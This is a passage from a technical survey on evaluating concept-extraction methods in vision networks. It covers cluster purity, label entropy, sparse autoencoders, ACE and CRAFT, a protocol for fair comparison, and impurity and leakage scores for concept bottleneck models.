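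Klotz and colleagues applied these measures to autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents, which they trained on whole-image representations from CLIP and DINOv2, a successor to DINO. To test the measures, they compared trained autoencoders on CLIP with an untrained one and with random activations. The matching score dropped clearly in both controls, and TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero. The MonoSemanticity score hardly changed. Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced this score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It measures how similar the images that strongly activate a latent are to one another. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all latents and acknowledge that it was not meant for scoring whole autoencoders.

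This result is relevant to label purity, although the comparison included neither top-image purity nor label entropy. CLIP already gives similar pictures similar representations, so even a latent with random weights may be most active on pictures that resemble one another and share a label. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this. An untrained autoencoder would be a better baseline because it would show how much of the purity comes from CLIP and how much from training the latents.

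Agreement with the labels and response to edited images sometimes diverged. For TopK, a common type of autoencoder, the adjusted matching score on birds rose as the number of latents increased to 2,048, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On scenes, the matching score levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, and TAPAScore declined at larger sizes for three of the four types. Across all the autoencoders, the two scores correlated positively on birds. On scenes, the correlation was close to zero when several latents could represent a concept, and negative when only one could. The results on scenes therefore don't support Klotz and colleagues' conclusion that the two scores largely agree. The researchers recommend moderate numbers of latents, although the best number varied with the dataset and the type of autoencoder.

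Their scores still depend on the annotations. If "striped" is missing from the list of attributes, no latent can be matched to it. If annotators marked it carelessly, TAPAScore is also less reliable, because the latents tested on edited images are chosen using those annotations.

### From transformers to convolutional networks

CLIP's image encoder, DINO and DINOv2 are transformers in these studies. Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on convolutional networks. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) includes a ResNet among its models and finds consistent trends across autoencoder types and settings.

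The formulas apply unchanged to convolutional networks because they use only an activation and a label for each image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 numbers, or 49 positions with 2,048 numbers each. An autoencoder can treat these positions like CLIP's patches. Label entropy can also be calculated without an autoencoder, by ranking images by a single filter's activation. In all these cases, label entropy still cannot exceed log₂ 10 for ten images, weak activations are ignored, and the results depend on the choice of labels.

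The values reported for CLIP do not apply to convolutional ImageNet classifiers. CLIP was trained on captions, which mention colours, styles and places as well as objects, whereas an ImageNet classifier was trained to separate the same 1,000 classes that researchers use to calculate label entropy. Latents in the classifier's last layers should therefore have low class entropy because they are close to the output, as with the cluster paths. The best number of latents may also differ. Lim and colleagues found that latents in CLIP's deeper layers captured more meaningful content than those in shallow layers. A similar progression seems likely in convolutional networks, where Zeiler and Fergus found edges in early layers and whole objects in later ones.

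## Comparing ACE, ICE, CRAFT and other extraction methods on one network

The extraction method with the highest purity on a network may not have found the best concepts. Some methods produce weights instead of clusters, some throw away most of their data, and some look at only one class at a time. These differences can affect purity as much as the quality of the concepts does.

### Segments and k-means: ACE

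ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, starts with 50 photographs of one class. The SLIC algorithm divides each photograph three times into connected regions of similar colour, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the large segments can capture objects and the small ones textures. This gives 145 overlapping segments per photograph and 7,250 per class. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty part of the frame with grey, and records the activations at a late layer of Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier. K-means then groups the segments into 25 clusters.

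ACE then keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, at most 1,000 of the 7,250 in total. It also drops clusters that are rare in the class, such as one made up of many pieces of the same lawn. It keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. The thresholds of 50 and 100 must apply to the clusters before trimming, since no cluster has more than 40 segments afterwards. Finally, ACE estimates how much each remaining concept affects the class score.

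### Weighted sums: CRAFT, ICE and sparse autoencoders

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, takes the photographs that the network assigns to one class and cuts rectangular crops from them. It averages each activation map over its positions, which gives a table A with a row for each crop and a column for each map. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimise

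½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W.

Each column of W is a pattern of activations that represents one concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains. Because no entry in either matrix is negative, concepts can add up but never cancel out. In the earlier two-number example, the patterns for "wheel" and "sky" might be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A crop of half a wheel against the sky might have the activations (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.5 times the first pattern plus 0.5 times the second. K-means would have to assign this crop to just one cluster.

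For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative weights that best reproduce the image's activations. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weights for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which may split the concept into sub-concepts.

ICE (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of factorisation to the activation maps without cutting crops first. Fel and colleagues object that it finds concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as two concepts. But if each row of the table holds the activations at a single position, the factorisation does not use that position's location, and it would separate the two kinds of grass only if the network represents them differently.

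Sparse autoencoders also describe activations as weighted sums, but they calculate the weights in one step with a trained encoder instead of solving a fitting problem for every image. They are also much larger. PatchSAE, described in the previous section, has 49,152 latents for 768 activations, whereas CRAFT needs far fewer concepts than there are activation maps. Researchers usually train autoencoders on all classes together.

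### From weights to members

Before calculating purity for a factorisation or an autoencoder, the researcher has to choose a rule that turns weights into membership.

The purity and entropy of the same concept depend on how patches are counted as its members. Suppose four patches have the following weights for a concept: two wheels with 0.9 and 0.7, a piece of asphalt with 0.4 and a piece of sky with 0.3. If members need a weight above 0.5, the concept contains only the wheels, so its purity is 1 and its entropy is 0. With a cutoff of 0.25, all four patches are members, the purity is 0.5 and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Another option is to count each patch in proportion to its weight, as in the label entropy of latents. The wheels then account for 1.6 of the total weight of 2.3, which gives a purity of 0.70 and an entropy of 1.19 bits.

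Assigning each patch to the concept with the largest weight produces ordinary clusters, but these clusters depend on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary in a factorisation. Multiplying a column of U by ten and dividing the matching column of W by ten leaves the product UWᵀ unchanged but assigns many more patches to that concept. Researchers therefore need to scale the columns of W to a common length before comparing weights across concepts or applying one cutoff to all of them.

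CRAFT's percentile rule for sub-concepts selects the top 10% of crops for each concept, so scaling the weights does not change a concept's members. But it also gives every concept the same number of crops. If only 20 of 1,000 crops show a police logo, the top 100 crops for a perfect logo concept include at least 80 without one. With 25 concepts, a crop belongs to 2.5 concepts on average, though some crops may belong to none.

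### Images, patches and positions

The methods also differ in what they group. ACE groups segments, CRAFT groups crops, and an autoencoder such as PatchSAE works on single positions. Lambert and colleagues group the 2,048 activation maps of a single photograph. These maps have no class labels, and giving them the photograph's label would make every cluster pure because all the maps would share it.

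Counting positions instead of images can change a concept's main label. Suppose a concept appears at one position in each of nine truck photographs and at 40 positions in one bus photograph. Its main label is "truck", with a class purity of 0.9, if we count images, but "bus", with a purity of 40/49, or 0.82, if we count positions.

ACE segments each image at three levels, so the same part of a photograph appears in a small, a medium and a large segment, which often look alike. If all three are assigned to one cluster, they count as three members although they provide little independent evidence. A comparison could avoid this by scoring every method on the same grid of positions. For ACE, each position would take the concept of the segment that covers it at one chosen level.

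The preparation of the patches matters too. Fel and colleagues use crops because ACE's grey filling can distort the activations and modern networks are often trained on crops. If CRAFT's concepts were purer than ACE's, the reason could be the crops, the factorisation or both. Running k-means on CRAFT's crops would help separate the two effects.

### Purity by construction

Because ACE works on one class at a time, every cluster has a class purity of 1 and a label entropy of 0. Assigning the segments to clusters at random would give the same scores. Running ACE on ten classes and merging the results doesn't change them, because each of the 250 clusters still comes from one class.

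A method that pools the ten classes before forming 250 clusters will almost certainly have lower class purity than ACE. It may have put the wheels of trucks and buses into one cluster, which shows that the network represents them similarly. ACE cannot find this in a single run because each run uses images from only one class. Comparing the methods by class purity would therefore penalise the pooled method for a correct finding.

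CRAFT selects photographs by predicted class, so its concepts are pure against predicted labels. Their purity against true labels mostly reflects the classifier's precision. If 90% of the photographs the network classifies as trucks show trucks, and every photograph supplies the same number of crops, then any way of clustering the crops gives a size-weighted purity of at least 0.9.

Concepts from a single class can still get an informative score if the researcher applies them to other classes. This means keeping W fixed and calculating weights for the new crops in CRAFT, or assigning new segments to the nearest concept in ACE. If a "wheel" concept extracted from truck photographs then picks up 60 truck wheels, 50 bus wheels and 10 bus headlights, its class purity falls from 1 to 0.5 because wheels are not specific to trucks. Its purity against part labels is 110/120, or 0.92, which is the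 better measure of whether the members belong together.

### How discarding hard patches raises purity

Segments far from the centre of their cluster are often ambiguous, so removing them tends to raise purity. ACE removes at least 86% of its segments this way. This is sensible when the aim is to show people clear examples, but it makes the purity of the remaining segments a poor basis for comparing methods.

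In a hypothetical example, two methods each sort 100 patches of wheels and 100 of headlights into two clusters. Method A puts 80 wheels and 20 headlights in one cluster and 20 wheels and 80 headlights in the other. Method B makes half as many mistakes, with splits of 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. If each method then discards the half of each cluster farthest from the centre, three of the 50 patches left in each cluster are in the wrong place for A and one for B.

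| Method | Coverage | Purity | Entropy (bits) | Purity × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all patches | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| A, nearest half | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| B, all patches | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| B, nearest half | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

If A discards patches and B doesn't, A has higher purity and lower entropy, although B is better whenever the two have equal coverage. Discarding doesn't move the centres of A's clusters, so it hasn't improved them. The last column gives the share of all 200 patches that are in a cluster and have that cluster's main label. This measure shows the effect of discarding, but it penalises discarding too heavily because it counts every discarded patch as an error, and a patch that shows nothing recognisable may be better left out.

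A curve of purity against coverage is more informative than either number alone. It is drawn by starting with the patches nearest to their centres and adding the others step by step. For ACE, this requires putting the discarded segments back into their original clusters. When testing the importance of concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues similarly assign every segment of a new image to the concept with the most similar examples.

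### A protocol for a fair comparison

These problems suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose one network and one layer, and pool equal numbers of photographs from several classes. Extract the concepts from one half of the photographs and score them on the other.
2. Give every method the same crops or positions.
3. Let every method extract the same total number of concepts, and repeat this for several totals.
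4. Fix the rule for membership before looking at any labels, and compare the methods at the same coverage.
5. Calculate purity and label entropy against part labels, and then against class labels, each with a shuffled-label baseline.
6. Report the cluster sizes, the average number of concepts per patch and the number of different labels that the concepts represent.
7. Repeat the extraction with different random starts.

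The third step matters because more clusters raise purity. *GCExplainer* (2021), which extracts concepts from graph neural networks by clustering, warns about comparing results for unequal numbers of clusters. It also uses "purity" to mean a distance between the graphs in a cluster, so lower values are better. Its values therefore should not be in the same table as the purity of image clusters.

Giving every method the same number of concepts can still favour some methods, however. An autoencoder with 25 latents would lose most of its usefulness, and a factorisation into as many concepts as there are activation maps has a trivial solution in which every map is its own concept. Testing several totals would at least show whether the ranking depends on the number. If a method is run separately on each class, the total should be divided among the classes, so that ten runs with 25 concepts each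 are compared with one pooled run with 250.

Counting the different labels helps reveal duplicate concepts. ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similar importance. If the annotators labelled all three "sea", each would be pure, and a list of 25 such concepts could have perfect purity while describing only a few things.

### Precision and coverage in five networks

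Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use part of this protocol in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. They argue that methods tied to one class cannot be compared directly with methods that search all classes at once. They therefore tested the factorisation that underlies ICE and CRAFT on pooled images, rather than ACE, ICE or CRAFT themselves. They also tested principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most.

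Their own method, EDDP, learns a set of detectors, one for each concept. Each detector computes a weighted sum of the activations at a position, and positions where the sum exceeds a threshold belong to the concept. Training adjusts the detectors so that each position clearly belongs to a few concepts, and penalises concepts that contain almost all positions or almost none. EDDP also uses the network's output to guide the search. The results here are for EDDP-U, one of its two variants.

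The researchers extracted concepts without labels from the last convolutional layer of five networks, then scored them against photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The table gives the precision of a concept's label, averaged over all concepts, and the coverage, counted in positions. Each method extracts seven concepts for every eight activation maps, or 448 to 1,792 concepts depending on the network.

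| Network | PCA: precision | PCA: coverage | Factorisation: precision | Factorisation: coverage | EDDP-U: precision | EDDP-U: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNet | 0.28 | 0.67 | – | – | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| ResNet50 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

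EfficientNet has no value for the factorisation because its activations can be negative. On three of the other four networks, EDDP-U has both higher precision and higher coverage than the factorisation, so discarding hard positions cannot explain its lead. Some of the lead in coverage comes from EDDP-U's training objective, which pushes every position into at least one concept, while PCA and the factorisation are fitted only to reproduce the activations.

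On VGG16, the factorisation has slightly higher precision than EDDP-U, but it covers only half of the positions. Average precision, which combines the precision at many thresholds, is 0.31 for the factorisation and 0.30 for EDDP-U. The two methods therefore rank positions about equally well, and the difference in precision probably comes from where the thresholds lie.

Coverage and precision can also move in opposite directions within the factorisation method. When Doumanoglou and colleagues increased the number of concepts from six to seven for every eight maps, precision rose and coverage fell on all four networks. The change was largest on ResNet50, where precision rose from 0.46 to 0.57 and coverage fell from 0.54 to 0.42. The larger number of concepts may also have contributed to the higher precision. Average precision did not change on VGG16 but rose on the other three networks, so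 the concepts themselves seem to have improved somewhat there.

Precision in this study is similar to purity but can be lower, because a concept's label is not always the most common one among its members. The researchers choose the label whose outlines overlap most with the concept, dividing the number of shared positions by the number that have the label, the concept or both. Suppose a concept has 100 members, all of them on cars and 80 of them on wheels, in a dataset with 10,000 car positions and 200 wheel positions. The overlap is 100/10,000, or 0.01, for "car" and 80/220, or 0.36, for "wheel". The concept is therefore labelled "wheel", with a precision of 0.8, although its purity is 1 because all its members are on cars. "Wheel" is probably the more useful name in a concept-based explanation.

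In all the methods, many concepts matched the same label. With 448 concepts on ResNet18, 372 of the factorisation's concepts overlapped well enough with some label to count as interpretable, but they represented only 194 different labels. EDDP-U had 364 interpretable concepts representing 222 labels, and PCA had 183 representing 65. PCA's concepts also overlapped heavily with each other. The average position belonged to about nine of them, compared with 1.8 for the factorisation and 1.3 for EDDP-U.

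### How well concepts predict the class

Another way to compare methods is to test how well a classifier can predict an image's true class from its concepts alone. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) did this with random forests in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*. Their method, NAVE, joins the activations from several depths of the network at each position and clusters the positions with k-means. They compared it with CRAFT, Net2Vec and CONE-SHAP, which, like ACE, cuts images into segments with SLIC. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for handwritten digits (MNIST), ten kinds of animals and vehicles (STL10) and 200 species of birds (CUB200).

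| Dataset | ResNet-50 itself | CRAFT | Net2Vec | CONE-SHAP | NAVE, last block | NAVE, last two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 10.0 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| STL10 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 10.4 | 88.7 | 89.5 |
| CUB200 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 1.1 | 61.6 | 66.0 |

The fairest comparison is between CRAFT and the version of NAVE that uses only the last block, because both start from the same activations. The two score almost the same on digits and STL10, and NAVE is 4.4 points ahead on birds. Still, the forests for NAVE received the share of the image that each cluster covers, while those for the other methods received the explanation maps themselves.

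CONE-SHAP does little better than guessing on any dataset. Boubekki and colleagues suspect that isolated segments differ too much from the network's training images. That would be a concern for ACE too, but Ghorbani and colleagues obtained coherent clusters from similar segments, so something else in the setup may be the cause.

For every method, the researchers fitted 20 concepts to each class and pooled them, giving 200 concepts for ten classes. They applied the pooled concepts to test images of all classes, so a perfect result was not guaranteed. But the concepts already contain information about the class labels, and the forests learn from the labels again, so it is unsurprising that some forests outperform the network.

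The forest's accuracy is also not a measure of purity. Suppose truck photographs are always 60% cluster 1 and 40% cluster 2, and bus photographs are always the reverse. Each cluster has a class purity of only 0.6, but a forest trained on these percentages can tell trucks from buses every time.

In a separate test, the researchers checked whether any of a method's segments matched the position of an object. For each photograph in a public collection, they found the largest box that fits inside each segment and kept the one that best matched the box around the object. The fit was good enough in 30.5% of cases for CRAFT and in 59.7% for NAVE with the last block. CRAFT had ten concepts per image and NAVE had five. It is unclear which method this favored, because having more concepts gives more boxes to choose from but may also cut the object into smaller pieces. They also ran CRAFT on one photograph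 at a time, although its designers intended it for sets of images.

### Scores that reward compactness or reconstruction

Comparisons without labels do not depend on purity, but they can favour a method in other ways. Lambert and colleagues compared k-means with three other clustering algorithms on a version of ResNet-50, using five clusters per photograph. They either reduced each activation map to a few numbers summarising its overall pattern or kept only the location of its highest value. K-means had the best average silhouette in both cases, 0.64 for patterns and 0.43 for locations. A Gaussian mixture, which fits overlapping bell-shaped distributions, had the worst, at −0.03 and 0.32.

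They also used the Calinski-Harabasz index, which divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them:

CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (n − K)].

Here B is the sum of squared distances from the cluster centres to the overall average, weighted by cluster size, and W is the sum of squared distances from the items to their own centres. K-means is designed to minimise W. Since B + W is constant for a given set of items, minimising W at a fixed K also maximises the index. The higher score of k-means on this index, 441 against 111 for the Gaussian mixture on patterns, is therefore largely due to what each algorithm optimises.

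The two ways of preparing the maps are harder to compare because distances mean different things in each. Patterns have the better silhouette, but locations have the better Calinski-Harabasz index, 949 against 441. Each map is an 8-by-8 grid, so 2,048 maps share only 64 possible locations, and many maps in a cluster have a distance of exactly zero between them.

These scores also depend on the number of clusters, K. Increasing K from three to nine lowered the silhouette score for patterns from 0.75 to 0.52 but raised it for locations from 0.43 to 0.46. For patterns, the researchers always summarised each map with K − 1 numbers, so each map had two numbers at K = 3 and eight at K = 9. The extra numbers may explain part of the fall in the silhouette score.

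*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) compares k-means with sparse autoencoders by how well their concepts reproduce a ResNet-50's activations. It uses bisecting k-means, which starts with one cluster and keeps splitting clusters in two, and gives both methods eight concepts for every activation map. The error is the length of the difference between the original and reproduced activations, divided by the length of the original.

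Bisecting k-means had a lower error than the autoencoder in six of the eight layers listed. In an early layer, its error was 0.37 and the autoencoder's was 1.90. The autoencoder's error exceeded 1 in all six of these layers, which is worse than replacing all the activations with zeros. This looks more like a failure of training or scaling than a general weakness of autoencoders. In the last two layers, where researchers usually look for objects and parts, the autoencoder was slightly better, with errors of 0.51 and 0.48 against 0.61 and 0.51.

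The comparison also calculated the weights differently for each method. The autoencoder's encoder produced them in one step, while Kim and colleagues fitted the weights for the k-means centres separately to each set of activations, which gives k-means soft membership. In the last layer, a typical position has non-zero weights for about 105 of the 16,384 k-means centres and about 143 of the autoencoder's latents. A purity calculation for k-means could use either the original clusters or these weights, and the results could be quite different.

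Even the original clusters would be difficult to score. Kim and colleagues collected 50,000 sets of activations per layer, one from each image, and favoured positions that contributed strongly to the network's output, so much of the background is missing before the clustering starts. If they formed the 16,384 clusters from these 50,000 sets, the average cluster has about three members. As with the small ImageNet paths, the purity would then be high even if the labels were random, at least 0.33.

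## Homogeneity and impurity scores in concept bottleneck networks

A concept bottleneck network learns class labels and concepts that people have annotated, such as "black beak" or "white wings", whereas concept extraction starts from a network that learned only class labels. In the notation f(x) = h(g(x)), g now outputs a representation of each annotated concept, and h predicts the class from these representations alone. Each concept therefore has a name and true labels to compare it with. Training may still put information unrelated to a concept's name into its representation, so the name can be misleading.

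These networks are attractive partly because experts can correct them. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies a medium-sized black bird with a black beak as a crow. If someone changes the size to "large" and leaves the other concepts alone, the network's answer may change to "raven". Researchers call changing a concept in this way an intervention.

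One can train g and h separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimises

class error + α × concept error,

so g can lower the total by adding information that helps h predict the class. How much it can add depends on the design:

- A Boolean bottleneck rounds each concept to 0 or 1.
- A fuzzy bottleneck passes on a probability between 0 and 1.
- A hybrid bottleneck adds extra numbers that have no concept labels.
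- A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and passes on p·v⁺ + (1−p)·v⁻, where p is the predicted probability of the concept.

### The concept alignment score

A probability is correct if it falls on the right side of 0.5, but there is no equally obvious way to say whether a vector is correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore cluster the test images by their representations of one concept and calculate the homogeneity of the clusters against that concept's true labels. The clustering algorithm is k-medoids, which works like k-means except that each centre has to be one of the data points. They repeat this for 2, 52, 102 and more clusters, up to the number of test images, and then do the same for every other concept. The concept alignment score is

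CAS = average homogeneity over all concepts and cluster counts.

Every network gets the same range of cluster counts, so nobody can choose a count that favours one of them. Tiny clusters still have an advantage after averaging, because in half of the possible clusterings the clusters contain fewer than two images on average. If half of the images have a concept and the representation is unrelated to it, clusters of equal size have an expected homogeneity of about 0.49, averaged over all cluster counts. The expected homogeneity is about 0.58 for a concept that only one image in ten has.

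The table gives the scores for three datasets. Dot is synthetic and has two concepts. CUB has 112 concepts and contains photographs of 200 bird species. The version of CelebA used here has six concepts and contains portraits in 256 classes. The first column gives the scores for a network of the same size trained to predict only the classes.

| Dataset | No concept labels | Boolean | Fuzzy | Hybrid | Concept embedding |
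|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| CUB | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| CelebA | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The network without concept labels scores only slightly above chance on Dot, but on CUB it scores as high as the Boolean and fuzzy bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect this is because some CUB concepts occur only in particular species. Images in a single-species cluster then also have the same labels for those concepts, so a network that has learned to recognise species gets a high score without learning the concepts separately. On CelebA, where the concepts are balanced across the classes, the network without concept labels has the lowest score.

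Homogeneity also does not measure what information a representation contains beyond the concept label. The concept embeddings for "has white wings" formed two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without, and each group had smaller clusters of birds of the same type. These smaller clusters do not lower the score, since all their members have the same wing label. The researchers regard the clusters as a sign of richer meaning, but the clusters also show that the "white wings" representation contains information about the species, which h can use to predict the class.

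### Oracle and niche impurity

A year later, an overlapping team proposed two scores for such additional information in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023). They call a representation pure if it predicts other concepts about as well as its own true label does. This sense of purity is unrelated to the share of a cluster's most common label. Some predictive power is legitimate because some concepts really do occur together. For example, many of the labels in CUB are highly correlated.

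For the oracle impurity score, they train a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the true label of concept j from the representation of concept i. They measure its success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with concept j gets a higher value than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Let A(i, j) be this value, and B(i, j) the value obtained from the true label of concept i instead of its representation. With k concepts,

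OIS = (2/k) × √(Σ [A(i, j) − B(i, j)]²),

where the sum runs over all pairs, including i = j. The factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1. Because the differences are squared, the score also rises if a representation predicts a label worse than it should, so a high value can mean missing information as well as extra information.

The niche impurity score looks for information spread over several representations. For each concept, one removes all representations whose absolute correlation with its label exceeds a threshold β, and measures how well a classifier can still predict the label from the rest:

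NIS = average AUC over all concepts and thresholds β from 0 to 1.

A score of about 0.5 means that the remaining representations reveal nothing.

Suppose a bottleneck has two concepts, "wheels" and "sky", and 100 photographs include 25 of each combination. The sky output is exactly 1 or 0. The wheel output is 0.98 for wheels with sky, 0.92 for wheels without sky, 0.08 for sky without wheels and 0.02 for neither. Grouping the wheel outputs into a high and a low cluster gives a purity of 1 and a label entropy of 0. Yet the presence of sky can be predicted perfectly from the wheel output, but no better than chance from the true wheel label, so A(wheels, sky) is 1 and B(wheels, sky) is 0.5. A and B are equal for the other three pairs, so the oracle impurity is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5.

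The last two columns compare this bottleneck with one whose wheel output is also exactly 1 or 0, assuming that the classifiers find all the available information.

| Measure | Question it answers | Leaky wheel output | Clean wheel output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster purity | Do images with similar wheel outputs agree on "wheels"? | 1 | 1 |
| Concept alignment score | Do images with similar outputs agree on that concept's label at many cluster counts? | 1 | 1 |
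| Oracle impurity | Does any one output predict the labels better or worse than its own true label would? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Niche impurity | Do outputs with little correlation to a label still predict it together? | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The hidden information makes interventions risky. If the network fails to detect the wheels in a photograph without sky, an expert would change the wheel output from 0.02 to 1. But 1 is closer to 0.98 than to 0.92, so *h* may respond as if the photograph also contained sky.

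### Can the scores find hidden information?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their scores on a larger version of this problem. They generated 3,000 examples with five concepts, each determined by the sign of a random number, and gave these numbers correlations of 0.25. In the pure version, a concept's output was a random value between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided both ranges into 16 equal slots and chose a slot according to which of the other four concepts were present.

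Oracle impurity rose from 0.047 in the pure version to 0.226 in the impure one, and niche impurity rose from 0.66 to 0.72. Both increases were statistically significant. Four established scores from disentanglement research, which aims to represent each independent factor in the data separately, changed by less than 0.005.

The scores detected the hidden information but seem to have underestimated it. If the random numbers have a variance of 1, the true label of one concept predicts another with an AUC of 0.58. In the impure version, a perfect classifier would reach an AUC of 1 for every pair, giving an oracle impurity of about 0.75. The small networks apparently missed most of the information, perhaps because the slots are only 0.003 wide. A low score is therefore weak evidence that nothing is hidden. The researchers found the scores stable once the helper networks were large enough, but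 they tested this on a different dataset. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the choice of classifier affects how stable its own measure is.

The niche score of 0.66 for the pure version is well above 0.5 because the concepts are themselves correlated. Unlike oracle impurity, niche impurity has no true-label baseline to subtract, so its values are hard to compare across datasets with different correlations.

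### Impurity in trained networks

In an experiment similar to the one with coloured squares on cats and dogs, the 2023 team trained a bottleneck network on small pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, and gave 75% of the training images a background shade that matched their class. On clean test images, this network recognised the concepts about as well as one trained on clean images, but it predicted the classes poorly, even though the concepts fully determine the class in this dataset. Both impurity scores were significantly higher for the network trained on the shaded backgrounds, which suggests that its concept outputs also encoded the background.

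The scores could detect the background only because the background was related to the annotated concepts through the class. If a wheel output encodes the time of day, and the time of day is unrelated to all the annotated concepts, both scores stay the same.

The team also compared two bottlenecks with similar concept and class accuracy. One passed on probabilities, and the other passed on logits, the unbounded numbers from which a network calculates probabilities. Setting randomly chosen concepts to their true values raised the class accuracy of the first network and lowered that of the second, which had considerably higher impurity. The method of intervention also differed, because logits have no natural values for "present" and "absent". To rule this out as the cause, the team compared two logit networks that differed only in the size of *h*. Interventions helped the network with lower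 impurity and harmed the other. Two pairs of networks are too few to establish a threshold for safe interventions. However, cluster purity could easily have missed the difference within each pair, since both networks recognised the concepts about equally well.

### Leakage from the class label

Concept leakage is unintended information in a concept's representation. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish leakage about other concepts from leakage about the class. For the second kind, they compare the mutual information between a concept's output and the class with that between the concept's true label and the class. If the class in the wheel example is "outdoors" whenever there is sky, the true wheel label provides 0 bits about the class and the leaky output provides 1 bit.

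In their medical example, a network recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept represents this, so joint training may encode it in the tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes what *h* uses as evidence of spread.

Parisini and colleagues report that their scores predict the effect of interventions substantially better than oracle and niche impurity do. They also find both kinds of leakage in concept embedding models, and argue that these models favour accuracy over interpretability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also describes them as prone to amplifying leakage. Yet concept embedding models had the highest alignment scores in the table above. This is compatible with leakage because alignment requires only that images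 with similar representations agree on the concept, and a vector can also encode other information.

Some extra information may be desirable. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, found that an embedding trained only on the label "contains vegetables" can also distinguish onions from carrots. They use sparse autoencoders to find such sub-concepts and then train a network that represents them explicitly. If "onions" were an annotated concept, oracle impurity would penalize the embedding for predicting onions better than the vegetable label does. An onion is a vegetable, so this extra detail fits the concept's name, whereas a signal about the kitchen wall would not, but oracle impurity does not distinguish the two cases. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga has also argued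 that some leakage can be necessary when the annotated concepts are incomplete, provided it stays in the right place.

Low leakage can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much extra information about the class their concepts leak. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic design 0.108. ECBM, an energy-based design, scored 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run, but the problem does not depend on the exact values.

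Annotation is expensive, so many recent bottlenecks learn their concepts from models such as CLIP instead of from people. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) tested three such designs on three datasets. The automatic labels could differ noticeably from expert annotations, and concept accuracy was not strongly related to other measures of concept quality, including leakage.

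### Are the predicted concepts in the image?

None of these scores measures where in the image a concept comes from. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, checked this for a post-hoc bottleneck, one added to a network after training. They took a ResNet-18 that classifies the CUB birds, found a concept activation vector for each of the 112 concepts, and trained a linear layer to predict the species from the resulting concept values. A concept's importance for an image is its value multiplied by its weight for the predicted species.

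The most important concept was present in only 49.3% of the test images, and in 55.4% of those the network classified correctly. For one image of an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat". When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by value alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of images, so the bottleneck detected concepts much better than the lower figure suggests. Part of the gap may arise because a negative value multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive importance, so the absence of a white throat can be good evidence for a redstart. An explanation that lists "white throat" is still misleading, but the mistake would be in failing to say that the concept is absent.

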